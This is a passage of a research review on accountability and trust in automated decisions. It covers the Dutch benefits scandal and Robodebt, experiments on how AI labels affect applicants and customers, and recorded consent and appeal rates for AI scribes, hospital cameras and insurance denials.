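After the Dutch cabinet resigned, trust fell, and within a year it was lower than before the pandemic. Resigning may still have helped, because trust might have fallen further if the cabinet had stayed. The scandal also coincided with other events. Trust had jumped at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and was likely to come down again, and the Netherlands held a national election in March 2021. In *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, Snel, Engbersen and colleagues found that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29%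 in the first year and a half of the pandemic, and they studied this fall in the context of the pandemic.

Trust in civil servants fell from 50% in 2020 to 43% in 2022, then rose to 47% in 2025, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. Trust in parliament kept falling, to 25%. Trust therefore partly returned to the group that includes the tax officials who ran the benefits system, but not to the politicians who resigned over it. However, the question covers all civil servants, most of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefits.

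### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation with a bad assumption in it, not machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared welfare payments with tax records, which gave only a person's annual income, and spread that income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her $26,000 for the year averaged $1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have been earning while she claimed. The government then sent her a debt notice, and she had to prove that she didn't owe the money.

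In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and it later promised refunds. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. It named the people it was referring for further investigation in a sealed chapter. The referrals were partly meant to hold individuals to account, according to the commission's text in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Australians learned that particular people might face consequences, but not who they were. In 2024 a disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

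The government's survey of trust in public services began in March 2019, near the end of the scheme, so it has no figure from before the scheme. In the 2023 results, after the scheme had ended, Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, was the least trusted service at 63%, compared with 91% for the electoral commission, according to Government News' *Survey reveals most and least trusted public services*. It was still one of the two least trusted in the following year's edition, *Trust in Australian public services* (2024).

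Centrelink improved by more than five percentage points on trust, satisfaction or both in 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025). This followed the royal commission's report, but people who said their trust in public services had grown mostly mentioned shorter waits, better digital services, clearer communication and more helpful staff. They were least satisfied with the options for giving feedback and with some parts of the process, such as how clearly a service explained its decisions.

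National surveys may also miss the people Robodebt hurt most. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* argues that the scheme damaged trust in government and automation particularly among people who depend on welfare, who make up only part of a national sample. General trust in government can also move sharply for other reasons. It fell to 27% after the bushfires of early 2020 and reached 57% that April, during the pandemic, according to surveys in Global Government Forum's *Australians’ trust in public services on the up*.

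No data from either country isolate the effect of accountability on trust. A study of that effect would need to follow affected families over time and compare those who learned who was responsible, and saw consequences, with those who did not.

### The person nearest the mistake

In both scandals, ministers or officials faced consequences, but only after inquiries that took years. A single wrong refusal or missed tumour rarely leads to such an inquiry, and people tend to blame whoever was closest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having little control over how the system behaved.

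This makes it hard to decide whom to name. The prostate patients and Wang and colleagues' participants wanted the accountable party to be someone close to them. But naming that person beforehand also tells people whom to blame afterwards, even if, as some of the Belgian doctors feared, that person can neither change nor audit the system. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues call clinicians who take the blame in this way "liability sinks" (*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*).

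Some clinicians already expect to be blamed for errors involving AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist asked about relying on AI said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 21 worried about their legal position if they overrode the AI. Only 4 said they looked less carefully at scans the AI had called clear, but people may not notice or admit doing this.

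*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people blamed institutions more after harm involving AI, unless clinicians had visibly engaged with the system's output. A hospital that names a doctor beside the AI's result may therefore be protecting itself as well as informing the patient.

Blame also gives the named person a reason to agree with the system. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

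The incentive is probably stronger in lending, because a wrongly approved loan is easier to see than a wrongly refused one. If a loan officer overrides a low score and the customer defaults, the bank has a bad loan under her name. If she follows a low score and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out, just as nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Printing her name on the refusal letter changes this only if refused applicants complain and somebody at the bank then checks whether the score was wrong.

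## Experiments in which the choice has real consequences

People who read about a judge or a loan officer in a study can blame them, forgive them or demand a review without consequences for themselves. Economists distrust such answers, so they usually pay participants according to what they choose. If 60 people in 100 say they want a human to read their loan application, an economist might offer those 60 people £5 each to accept an algorithm instead, and count how many refuse.

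Paying participants according to their choices addresses two weaknesses of surveys. Participants can't approve of every safeguard at once, because choosing one costs them something, and they don't have to predict their own reactions, because the experimenter observes them. The payments are meant to ensure that people do best by choosing what they actually prefer. Participants often make several decisions, and the computer picks one at random to pay, so nobody gains by gambling in one round to balance a safe choice in another.

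The stakes in these experiments are also usually small, and participants know they are being studied. Field experiments avoid much of this by testing people as they look for work or take a sales call in ordinary life. Even then, a choice does not measure trust directly. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a selective review of paid and field experiments since 2020, warns against inferring warranted trust from use, acceptance or delegation alone. For example, a manager may follow an algorithm because she trusts it or because it gives her something to blame.

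Money also changes how people use AI, though not always in the same direction. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately than other participants, although both groups had the same advice available. Without AI, the money made no difference to accuracy. But in an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described by Irlenbusch, people on performance pay relied on algorithmic advice more than people on fixed pay. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which tested payment schemes on 180 people, attributes some over-reliance on AI to badly aligned incentives. Answers given with no money at stake could therefore overstate or understate people's wariness of AI.

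### Applying for a job that AI will judge

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, gave 1,191 UK residents a choice between £4 for certain and a contest for £16. Each participant wrote a short job application, describing among other things how well they had done at an arithmetic task. The researchers put them in groups of four. Anyone who entered the contest won £16 if their application ranked first, and nothing otherwise. Since one person in four comes first, entering was worth £4 on average, the same as not entering.

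Participants made this choice four times, once for each way of scoring the applications. The human scorers were 600 other people, who earned more if the candidate they ranked first had solved more sums. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. These are the shares who applied:

| Who scored the applications | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Human, after seeing GPT's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
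| GPT, after seeing the human's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

When GPT replaced the human, applications fell by about 3 percentage points among men and 4.6 among women. Both drops were statistically significant, though the men's only just (p = 0.048). When a human saw GPT's score but had the final say, neither men's nor women's applications fell significantly. Women's applications were still 2.4 points lower than with a human alone, so giving a human the final say may have reversed only about half of the drop among women. When GPT had the final say, a human's advice did little to reassure women.

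Someone came first in every group, regardless of who did the scoring, so GPT could not have lowered everyone's chances. A general fall in applications must have another cause, such as dislike of the AI, uncertainty about what it rewards, or mistaken beliefs about how it would rank applicants.

Taking the £4 instead of applying probably cost some people money. The researchers scored every application, including those of people who took the £4, so they could tell who would have done well. Women who had avoided competing in an earlier part of the experiment received the best evaluations of any group when GPT judged alone, but only 19% of them applied to it, compared with 23% when a human judged. Men who had chosen to compete applied about equally often under every arrangement. The researchers had not registered predictions about these groups in advance, so the pattern needs confirming.

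If an AI label on the bank's application form puts someone off applying, she never receives a refusal letter, so the letter can't affect her reaction. A bank that surveyed only refused applicants would miss her.

### AI labels on real offers

In *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, Keppeler (2024) reports a field experiment with a public organisation that was approaching 2,000 possible recruits. Candidates who learned that the organisation had used AI showed significantly less interest in the offer.

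Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, measured how students responded to job matches credited to an employer or an algorithm. They emailed 4,534 students at a US university about real part-time jobs that suited their field of study. The emails credited the match to the employer, credited it to an algorithm, or named no source. Both credits were truthful because employers had chosen keywords, which a search then matched to students' LinkedIn profiles.

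On average, 8.2% of students clicked on the job. The AI label lowered this by 2.3 percentage points, or 28%. (The paper's introduction gives the fall as 8.2 points, but that is the overall click rate.) Naming the employer raised clicks by only 0.1 points compared with naming no one. With around 1,500 students in each group, the margin of error for that difference is about two points, so a small benefit is possible. But the researchers' explanation is the most likely one, that students assume a person at the company picked them unless they are told otherwise. The same assumption may explain the weak Belgian results on human review.

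A student may ignore the AI's recommendation without distrusting it. An algorithm can contact thousands of people instantly, so she may expect more rivals for the job. In the 2023 version, the drop came mainly from students outside STEM fields. Bana and Boudreau took this as a sign of aversion to algorithms, although the two groups did not differ significantly. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, apparently a later version of the same research with 4,562 job seekers, also reports a drop of about a quarter. It puts more weight on job seekers' expectations about competition and the quality of the match, and finds that these patterns are strongest among students with a technical background. If that account is right, the label lowered participation by giving people useful information.

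The largest effect of an AI label comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The company was in Asia and the calls offered existing borrowers a loan renewal, according to Leeuwis in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it identified itself as a chatbot at the start. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

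The fall in sales was smaller among customers with experience of AI, and when the disclosure came late. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the publisher's press release, lists "after the purchase" as one of the timings. Disclosing that late may protect sales, but customers get the information too late to use it. Lost sales are also a poor measure of harm to customers, who may be better off without another loan.

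This was before the current generation of language models, and later results are milder. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with a voice chatbot that called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. When the company added filler words and interjections to make it sound more human, responses rose by 5.6% and intentions to accept an order by 10.1%, which seemed to offset the effect of disclosure. These features don't tell the driver whether the dispatcher is reliable, so any trust they add is unwarranted. A regulator that checked only for disclosure would miss them.

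The drivers and borrowers had not asked to be called and lost little by hanging up. Job applicants have more reason to stay on the line. In an experiment described in Bloomberg Law's *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,000 job seekers to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human, or a choice between them. The interviews were for jobs in the Philippines, and the AI agent disclosed that it was an AI. According to Shein's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. They may have found it more convenient or less frightening without trusting its judgement more.

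In some cases an AI label attracts people because they distrust the human alternative. Irlenbusch cites a field experiment by Avery and colleagues on recruitment for technology jobs. Telling candidates that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men, which closed the gap between them. In the UK contest, by contrast, AI put women off more than men. This may be because women in technology have more reason to expect a biased recruiter, though the two experiments also differ in many other ways. Some people in the Chinese quarantine study also seemed to prefer a model to an official who might treat them badly.

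### Working for an algorithm

All of these experiments measure a reaction to a single offer, but people might get used to AI by dealing with it, or turn against it after a bad decision. Researchers tested this in 2023 by hiring American workers on Mechanical Turk, 1,502 of whom completed the final survey.

In February the workers answered a paid survey that asked, among other things, whether they supported using algorithms instead of humans for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. They could then do a further task, either rating comments for $3 or cataloguing short texts for $1. Three days later they learned which task they had. Some read that an algorithm had judged their suitability, and others that a named staff member had. The researchers had actually assigned the tasks at random, and everyone did the same work, described in different ways.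 Four to seven days afterwards, a seemingly unrelated employer asked them about algorithms in government again.

Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on those views, whether it had given the worker the better job or the worse one. The estimated effects on the researchers' index of support were between 0.001 and 0.010, and none was statistically significant. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with an algorithmic boss correctly recalled at the end that their boss was an algorithm. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work, and there was weaker evidence that they did it less accurately.

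The workers' reading did change their views. They had to classify experts' comments about AI or, for comparison, about fashion. Those who read mostly favourable comments about AI became more supportive of its use in public policy, by about 0.04 on the same index, and this small change was still measurable days later. News about AI may therefore affect public opinion more than people's own dealings with it, perhaps because people don't connect a decision about a $2 bonus with decisions about parole.

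More than a third of the workers commented on the decision when given the chance, and about three-quarters of these had been given the worse job. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Another, whose boss was human, wrote, "Danielle has no idea who I am". Giving a name did not stop workers from feeling that the decision-maker knew nothing about them. The experiment can't isolate the effect of a name, though, because the named person made the decision in place of the algorithm instead of being accountable for the algorithm's decision. The experiment also dates from early 2023, when only 15% of the participants were familiar with ChatGPT.

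### Showing borrowers their score

Besides disclosing that it uses AI, a bank could tell applicants what the algorithm predicted about them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested how this disclosure affects the prediction. Participants played borrowers in an investment game. An investor with 10 units of money could keep them or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 and could return any amount. If the borrower returned 15, both ended up with 15, but if the borrower returned nothing, the investor lost all 10.

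An algorithm predicted from survey answers whether each borrower would return more than 10. In the main version, borrowers learned that the investor could see the prediction. Before learning the prediction themselves, they said how much they would return if it was favourable and if it was unfavourable, and the answer that applied determined their real earnings. For any borrower who would otherwise have returned the same amount in both cases, at least one of the two predictions had to be wrong, so the researchers could see how a wrong prediction affected the amount returned.

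Borrowers' behaviour moved towards their scores. Bauer and Gill suggest that the score may act as a reference point for what is normal. It may also act as an excuse, because a borrower whose investor went ahead despite a bad score can tell himself that the investor didn't much care about being repaid. When the investor had overridden the score, algorithmic scores shifted borrowers' behaviour but scores from human experts did not.

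In lending, this would matter most for people who get a loan despite a low score. Telling them the score might make them slightly less likely to repay, and the bank would then count the defaults as proof that its system worked. However, the game lasted only one round, and its borrowers faced no collection agency or damaged credit record. Transparency still gave people the information they would need to challenge a score, but it had a side effect that a survey about fairness would not detect.

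### Who answers when the money is real

Accountability is one of five main subjects in Irlenbusch's review, but most of the experiments he covers put participants in the position of the person making a decision rather than the person affected by it. These experiments test whether decision-makers use AI to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech found that participants delegated moral choices that affected real donations to AI more often than to another person. Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to request dishonest behaviour from an AI when they could do it indirectly, for example by setting it a goal.

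Delegating a task to a machine can protect people from some of the punishment for failure. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022), people were punished less for a bad financial result if they had delegated the task to a machine that failed than if they had failed themselves. Delegating to another person gave no comparable protection. Following an algorithm did not protect the American judge either, perhaps because the judge still made the decision, whereas the people in Feier's experiment had delegated it. The more fully an organisation hands a decision to AI, the more it may need a rule that keeps someone accountable, because the people affected may not insist on one.

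Responsibility can also make people too cautious. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers resisted algorithmic advice more because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Naming the loan officer could therefore lead her to ignore a good score, as well as to follow a bad one to avoid blame.

An experiment that does vary accountability is still running and is due to end in December 2027. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered it at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. Participants forecast product demand, and most participants get help from an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is. The researchers also vary what participants learn about the tool's reliability.

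The main measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's first forecast and the AI's that the person moves after seeing the AI's. Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees the AI predict 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of a possible 40, a weight of 0.75. A second experiment will separate accountability into who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors the tool's performance and whether users can challenge its output. That would help to show which part of accountability affects trust, which the vignette studies have mostly left unanswered.

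Each experiment will have about 400 participants in five groups. If the researchers compare the two groups who are responsible with the two who are not, they will have an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of about 0.31. The effects of accountability in the Chinese welfare experiment were about 0.2 or less, and an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small. The participants are also users of AI, like loan officers, rather than people about whom AI makes decisions.

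### Larger or smaller than in the vignettes

Vignette studies usually measure differences in ratings, while field experiments measure how many people clicked or bought. One way to compare them is to assume that willingness to act follows a bell curve and that people act once it passes a threshold. A fall in the share of people who act can then be converted to a Cohen's d.

| Type of experiment | What AI did | What people said or did | Approximate d |
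|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | Wrote or helped to write medical advice | Said they would follow it | 0.3 |
| Vignette | Helped a doctor with diagnosis | Said they would make an appointment | 0.4 |
| Paid | Judged applications instead of a human | Gave up £4 to apply | 0.09 (men), 0.13 (women) |
| Field | Matched students to jobs | Clicked on the job | 0.16 |
| Field, 2019 | Made a sales call | Renewed a loan | 0.7 to 1.0 |

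The loan figure assumes that between 5% and 25% of customers would have bought from a chatbot that didn't identify itself. Excluding that older result, AI labels seem to have at most about half as much effect on real choices as they do in vignettes. This comparison is rough because the vignettes are about medicine and the real choices are about jobs.

Part of the gap between these experiments and the vignettes comes from people who never see the label. Only about four in ten students opened the email about a job, and among those who did, the AI label had an effect of about d = 0.23, close to the effect in the vignettes. In a real choice, an applicant who wants the £16 or the job also has a reason to put up with an AI that she would rate poorly in a survey.

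The best comparison would measure ratings and behaviour in the same people. The study of British readers of medical advice came closest. Those who saw an AI label rated the advice lower but saved the link to the service about as often as other readers. The American workers changed their behaviour but not their opinions about policy. Surveys can therefore miss real reactions as well as exaggerate them.

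Real disclosures of AI usually reduce participation, which is the same direction of effect as in the vignettes. The exceptions depend on what the AI replaces, as with the women applying for technology jobs. In other paid experiments the label had little or no effect. Irlenbusch cites one by Leib and colleagues in which people followed AI advice to be dishonest about as much when they knew its source as when they didn't. He also cites auctions in which people bid almost the same for art by humans and by AI, because those who liked the technology offset those who didn't.

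Explanations seem to have less effect when money is at stake. German participants considered automated decisions much fairer when a letter gave reasons specific to the individual. But in a paid experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, explaining how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. The two results may be compatible, because the first explanation was about a particular person's case and the second was about the system in general.

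Almost no experiments with real choices test accountability itself. Most vary whether AI is involved, and a few vary who has the final say. Irlenbusch lists liability rules and procedures for challenging decisions among the subjects future experiments should cover. In none of the experiments he describes did researchers tell people who would be accountable for an AI decision about them and then observe whether they accepted it, appealed or took their business elsewhere.

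## Records from deployed systems: refusals, opt-outs and appeals

Hospitals and insurers record some behaviour that experiments rarely capture. Many clinics ask patients for permission before using AI to take notes, and a few count the refusals. American health insurers have to report how many denials patients and doctors appeal, and how many of those the insurers reverse. In both kinds of record, people object much less often than they say they would in surveys.

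### Agreeing to an AI note-taker

Doctors in several countries now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes for the doctor to check. A patient who refuses the scribe still sees the same doctor, who types the notes instead. Since patients lose so little by refusing, the number of refusals ought to be a fair guide to how many people object.

In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed patients waiting at an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered, 48% said they would be likely to opt in to an AI scribe, 24% said they would be unlikely to, and the rest were neutral.

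*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 pilot of an AI scribe at NYU Langone Health in New York. Of 103 patients, 81.6% consented after reading a short description of the scribe, but only 55.3% did after reading a fuller one that covered its AI features, how it stored data and which companies took part.

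These choices were almost certainly survey answers, although the paper's results are worded as though patients had made them in the clinic. The researchers recruited the 103 patients through a commercial research app and paid them $30 each for an hour-long survey, which included hypothetical scenarios about consent. The paper calls the two descriptions "sample consent language".

The survey was open only to patients who said they had already had a visit with a scribe. NYU required clinicians to ask for spoken consent at each visit, so most of these patients had presumably agreed to a scribe before. When given the fuller description, 45% refused, including at least 27 people who had just agreed after the short one. The fuller text added several details at once, so it isn't clear which one led them to refuse. The companies' involvement is a likely reason, since 59% did not want the scribe's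 vendor to have their data. The respondents were younger and better educated than most patients, with an average age of 37.

Who patients would hold accountable also depended on the type of failure. If the scribe contributed to a medical error, 64% would hold the doctor accountable and 24% the vendor. For a data breach, 77% would hold the vendor accountable and 6% the doctor. A consent form that named only the doctor would therefore leave out the party most patients would hold accountable for a breach.

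Recorded refusals are much rarer. Kaiser Permanente reports that 7,260 doctors it works with in Northern California used an AI scribe in 2,576,627 patient visits between October 2023 and December 2024. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics notified them in a standard way, such as by a sign or a spoken explanation, according to a study of this programme by Tierney and colleagues, cited by Lawrence and colleagues. During the first rollout, doctors asked for consent, and clinics put up posters and offered a one-page handout, according to the American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. These patients probably learned about as much as NYU's short description contained, yet 18% of the NYU patients given that description refused.

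British figures are less precise. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (*Ambient AI in primary care*, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Only 89 of the 141 routinely asked for consent, and 79 of those 89 said that 10% of their patients or fewer declined. These rates are doctors' estimates rather than counts, and "10% or fewer" could mean Kaiser's rate or one twenty times as high.

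*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small pilot in palliative medicine in which two trainee doctors got consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead with the scribe. This isn't strong evidence of universal approval, because even if 13% of patients would refuse, a doctor would get 21 agreements in a row about one time in twenty.

### Cameras in hospital rooms

The Mayo Clinic's hospital in Florida asked patients to agree to cameras and sensors in their rooms, which staff could use to watch for risks and provide care remotely. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, analysed the records of 9,522 of these patients, admitted between January 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95.8% consented and 1.9% refused or later withdrew their consent. The hospital had no completed answer for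 the other 2.2%.

The consent form covered some of the issues that deterred NYU's patients. The hospital stated that outside partners might use the data, with identifying details removed, to develop technology, that refusing would not affect care, and that patients could change their minds at any time. However, the researchers' summary of the form mentions cameras and sensors rather than AI, so the refusal rate does not measure the effect of an AI label.

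Few patients refused overall, but refusal rates differed between groups. The rate was 3.7% among Black patients and 1.7% among white patients, and it was 3.2% among patients under 45 and 1.3% among those aged 75 or over. The oldest patients were the most likely to have no completed answer, perhaps because some were too ill or confused to give one. Godsey and colleagues could not adjust for education or patients' earlier experiences of health care, so they do not claim to know why the groups differed.

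The age pattern in hospital refusals differs from the one in a survey at the English fracture clinic, where 8 of the 21 respondents aged 60 or over preferred that doctors not use AI scribes at all, compared with none of the 15 aged 45 to 59. The technologies and countries differ, and the English sample is tiny, but the age groups that object most in a questionnaire may not be those that refuse most in a hospital.

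### Objections that leave no record

Some patients who let their doctor use an AI scribe did not want it used again. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 patients of Stanford Health Care in California between May and July 2025, after visits in which the doctor had used a scribe. Clinicians had to tell everyone in the room about the recording, and patients could decline it. When asked about a future visit with the same clinician, 73.6% wanted the scribe again, 18.9% did not, and the rest skipped the question.

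Some of the 18.9% may have had no objection until they saw the scribe at work, and the researchers did not ask for reasons. The question also forced a choice, so a mild preference counted the same as a strong objection. Most respondents were 70 or over, and the response rate is unknown. Still, a clinic that counted only refusals would have recorded all of the 18.9% as accepting the scribe.

Kaiser's figures allow a similar comparison within one organisation. Of 118 patients who answered a survey after a visit with a scribe, 8% felt some discomfort with it, at least sixteen times the share of patients who refused. The ratio is rough because only about nine people felt uncomfortable, but even half that rate of discomfort would be far above the refusal rate.

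Patients can also object by saying less. In the NYU survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe were recording, 41% about sexual health and 52% about illegal activity. Kaiser's mental health doctors were among the most likely to use the scribe. If patients there held something back, their records would still show consent and seemingly complete notes.

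Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024. Seven described patients becoming more guarded about what they disclosed. One doctor's patient agreed to the scribe and later asked to have it turned off. Another doctor's patient did not want a sensitive problem recorded, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. That doctor thought the patient wanted a person, and nobody else, to form a view of him. The Norwegian prostate patients wanted something similar from their doctors, though in the Toronto study the AI only took notes.

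### Patients whom nobody asks

A refusal rate also leaves out everyone the doctor never asked. Some of the NYU clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would not like the scribe. One of the Toronto doctors usually didn't bring it up in very sensitive appointments, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. Skipping these patients removes likely objectors from the count. Suppose 100 of a doctor's 1,000 patients would refuse. If she correctly guesses 80 of them and leaves the scribe off for their visits, she asks 920 people and 20 refuse. Her refusal rate is then 2.2% instead of 10%.

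The time it takes is another reason for doctors not to ask. One Toronto doctor needed two to five minutes of a ten-to-fifteen-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. An NYU doctor said that when every second counts, "a consent plus an explanation is a waste of time". Another had noticed that the question itself made some patients suspicious, as the pessimistic view of disclosure predicts.

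Kaiser's low figure probably has little to do with doctors leaving out patients they expected to object. Of 102 adult and family doctors there who answered a survey, 63% said they used the scribe in every in-person visit, and another 29% said they used it in most.

In Britain the larger gap is among doctors who do not ask. More than a third of the GPs using an AI scribe did not routinely seek consent. One compared the scribe to a Dictaphone, which she had never asked permission to use. Another relied on notices on the practice's doors and desks. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance, shows that countries differ on whether notices are enough. Australian guidance accepts posters in the waiting room, while a checklist in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan calls for written consent. The review points out that a notice tells patients AI is present without giving them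 a moment to decide, as a request for consent does. Where there is only a poster, a patient who objects has to raise the matter herself.

### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurance offers a guide to how many people act on a refusal letter. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the figures that insurers report to the government.

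The insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed, or about 9% of all denials.

The high success rate does not prove that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, may show this pattern. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won about a quarter of the appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, but won nearly two-thirds.

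But selection probably doesn't fully explain the high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while insurers kept reversing more than 80% of the appealed denials. If the people who appealed in 2019 had been nearly the only ones with good cases, the additional appeals should have failed more often. Many of the denials that nobody appealed would probably have been reversed too.

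People contest an even smaller share of denials in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims for in-network treatment. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal. Unlike the Medicare Advantage requests, these claims were filed after treatment. Many denials had administrative causes, such as a duplicate claim, and only 5% of the reasons concerned medical necessity, so customers probably often had little to contest.

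People recall appealing more often than these records suggest. In a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, about half of the privately insured Americans who had experienced a denial said they had appealed, according to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials*. The survey and the records count different things, since a family may remember one denied operation but forget five denied blood tests, and may think of an angry phone call as an appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had any problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

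None of these records separates AI-assisted denials from the rest, so they can't show whether people contest a machine's decision more readily than a person's. In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states that uses technologies such as AI to review requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. Appeals from that trial would be more relevant evidence.

Appeals are probably even rarer in lending than in insurance, because a refused borrower can apply to another bank the same day, while a patient who needs an operation usually has only one insurer. If a bank receives few appeals, its applicants might be satisfied, or they might have gone to a competitor.

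### Stated and observed objections side by side

The table compares the survey answers with the records. The RAND figure comes from the experiment on a wrongly refused unemployment benefit.

| Decision | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to let AI take notes | 18% refused after a short description and 45% after a fuller one (Lawrence and colleagues); 24% were unlikely to opt in (Kathiramalai and colleagues) | Under 0.5% refused at Kaiser; 10% or fewer, by most UK GPs' estimates (Blease and colleagues) |
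| Whether to have the AI note-taker again | 19% would rather not (Shah and colleagues) | All had just had a visit in which the doctor used it |
| Whether to contest a refusal | 61% would find an AI refusal unfair and complain or appeal (RAND); about half of people with a denial said they had appealed (American Hospital Association) | 11.5% of denials appealed in Medicare Advantage (KFF); about 0.3% on HealthCare.gov (KFF) |

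Surveys evidently predict poorly how many people will refuse or appeal. The gaps between survey answers and recorded behavior are rough estimates, because the populations differ and no study followed the same people from a questionnaire to a decision. But the gaps are so wide and so consistent in direction that differences between samples are unlikely to explain them.

### Why so few people object

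Defaults are a likely reason that few people refuse or appeal, because people tend to leave things as they are. An insurer's denial stands unless somebody appeals, and a clinic that relies on posters records the visit unless the patient objects. Defaults can't explain the Florida results, where the cameras stayed off unless the hospital had a record of consent, and 95.8% of patients gave it. But signing may still feel like the default when the consent form arrives with the rest of the admission paperwork, because the patient is already signing other forms.

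Trust in their own doctor probably makes patients more willing to accept AI. Several NYU patients wrote that they would accept the scribe because they trusted their doctor. At the English fracture clinic, 56% trusted their doctor to use AI appropriately, compared with 48% who trusted the health system to protect their data. But only 19 of the 54 patients there said a clinician's recommendation would make them more likely to consent, and 6 said it would make them less likely.

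A patient may also agree because the doctor is sitting there. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one NYU clinician asked, and one patient suggested that front-desk staff should ask instead, so that nobody felt pressured. The Florida hospital usually did something similar, asking patients at registration, away from the treating doctor, and hardly any refused. Refusals can therefore be rare even when patients aren't swayed by affection for a particular doctor or embarrassment in front of one. These patients may have agreed because they trusted the hospital, since the Mayo Clinic is famous and many of its patients presumably chose it. Godsey and colleagues also mention less flattering possibilities, including the distraction of acute illness and a fear that refusing would affect care whatever the form said.

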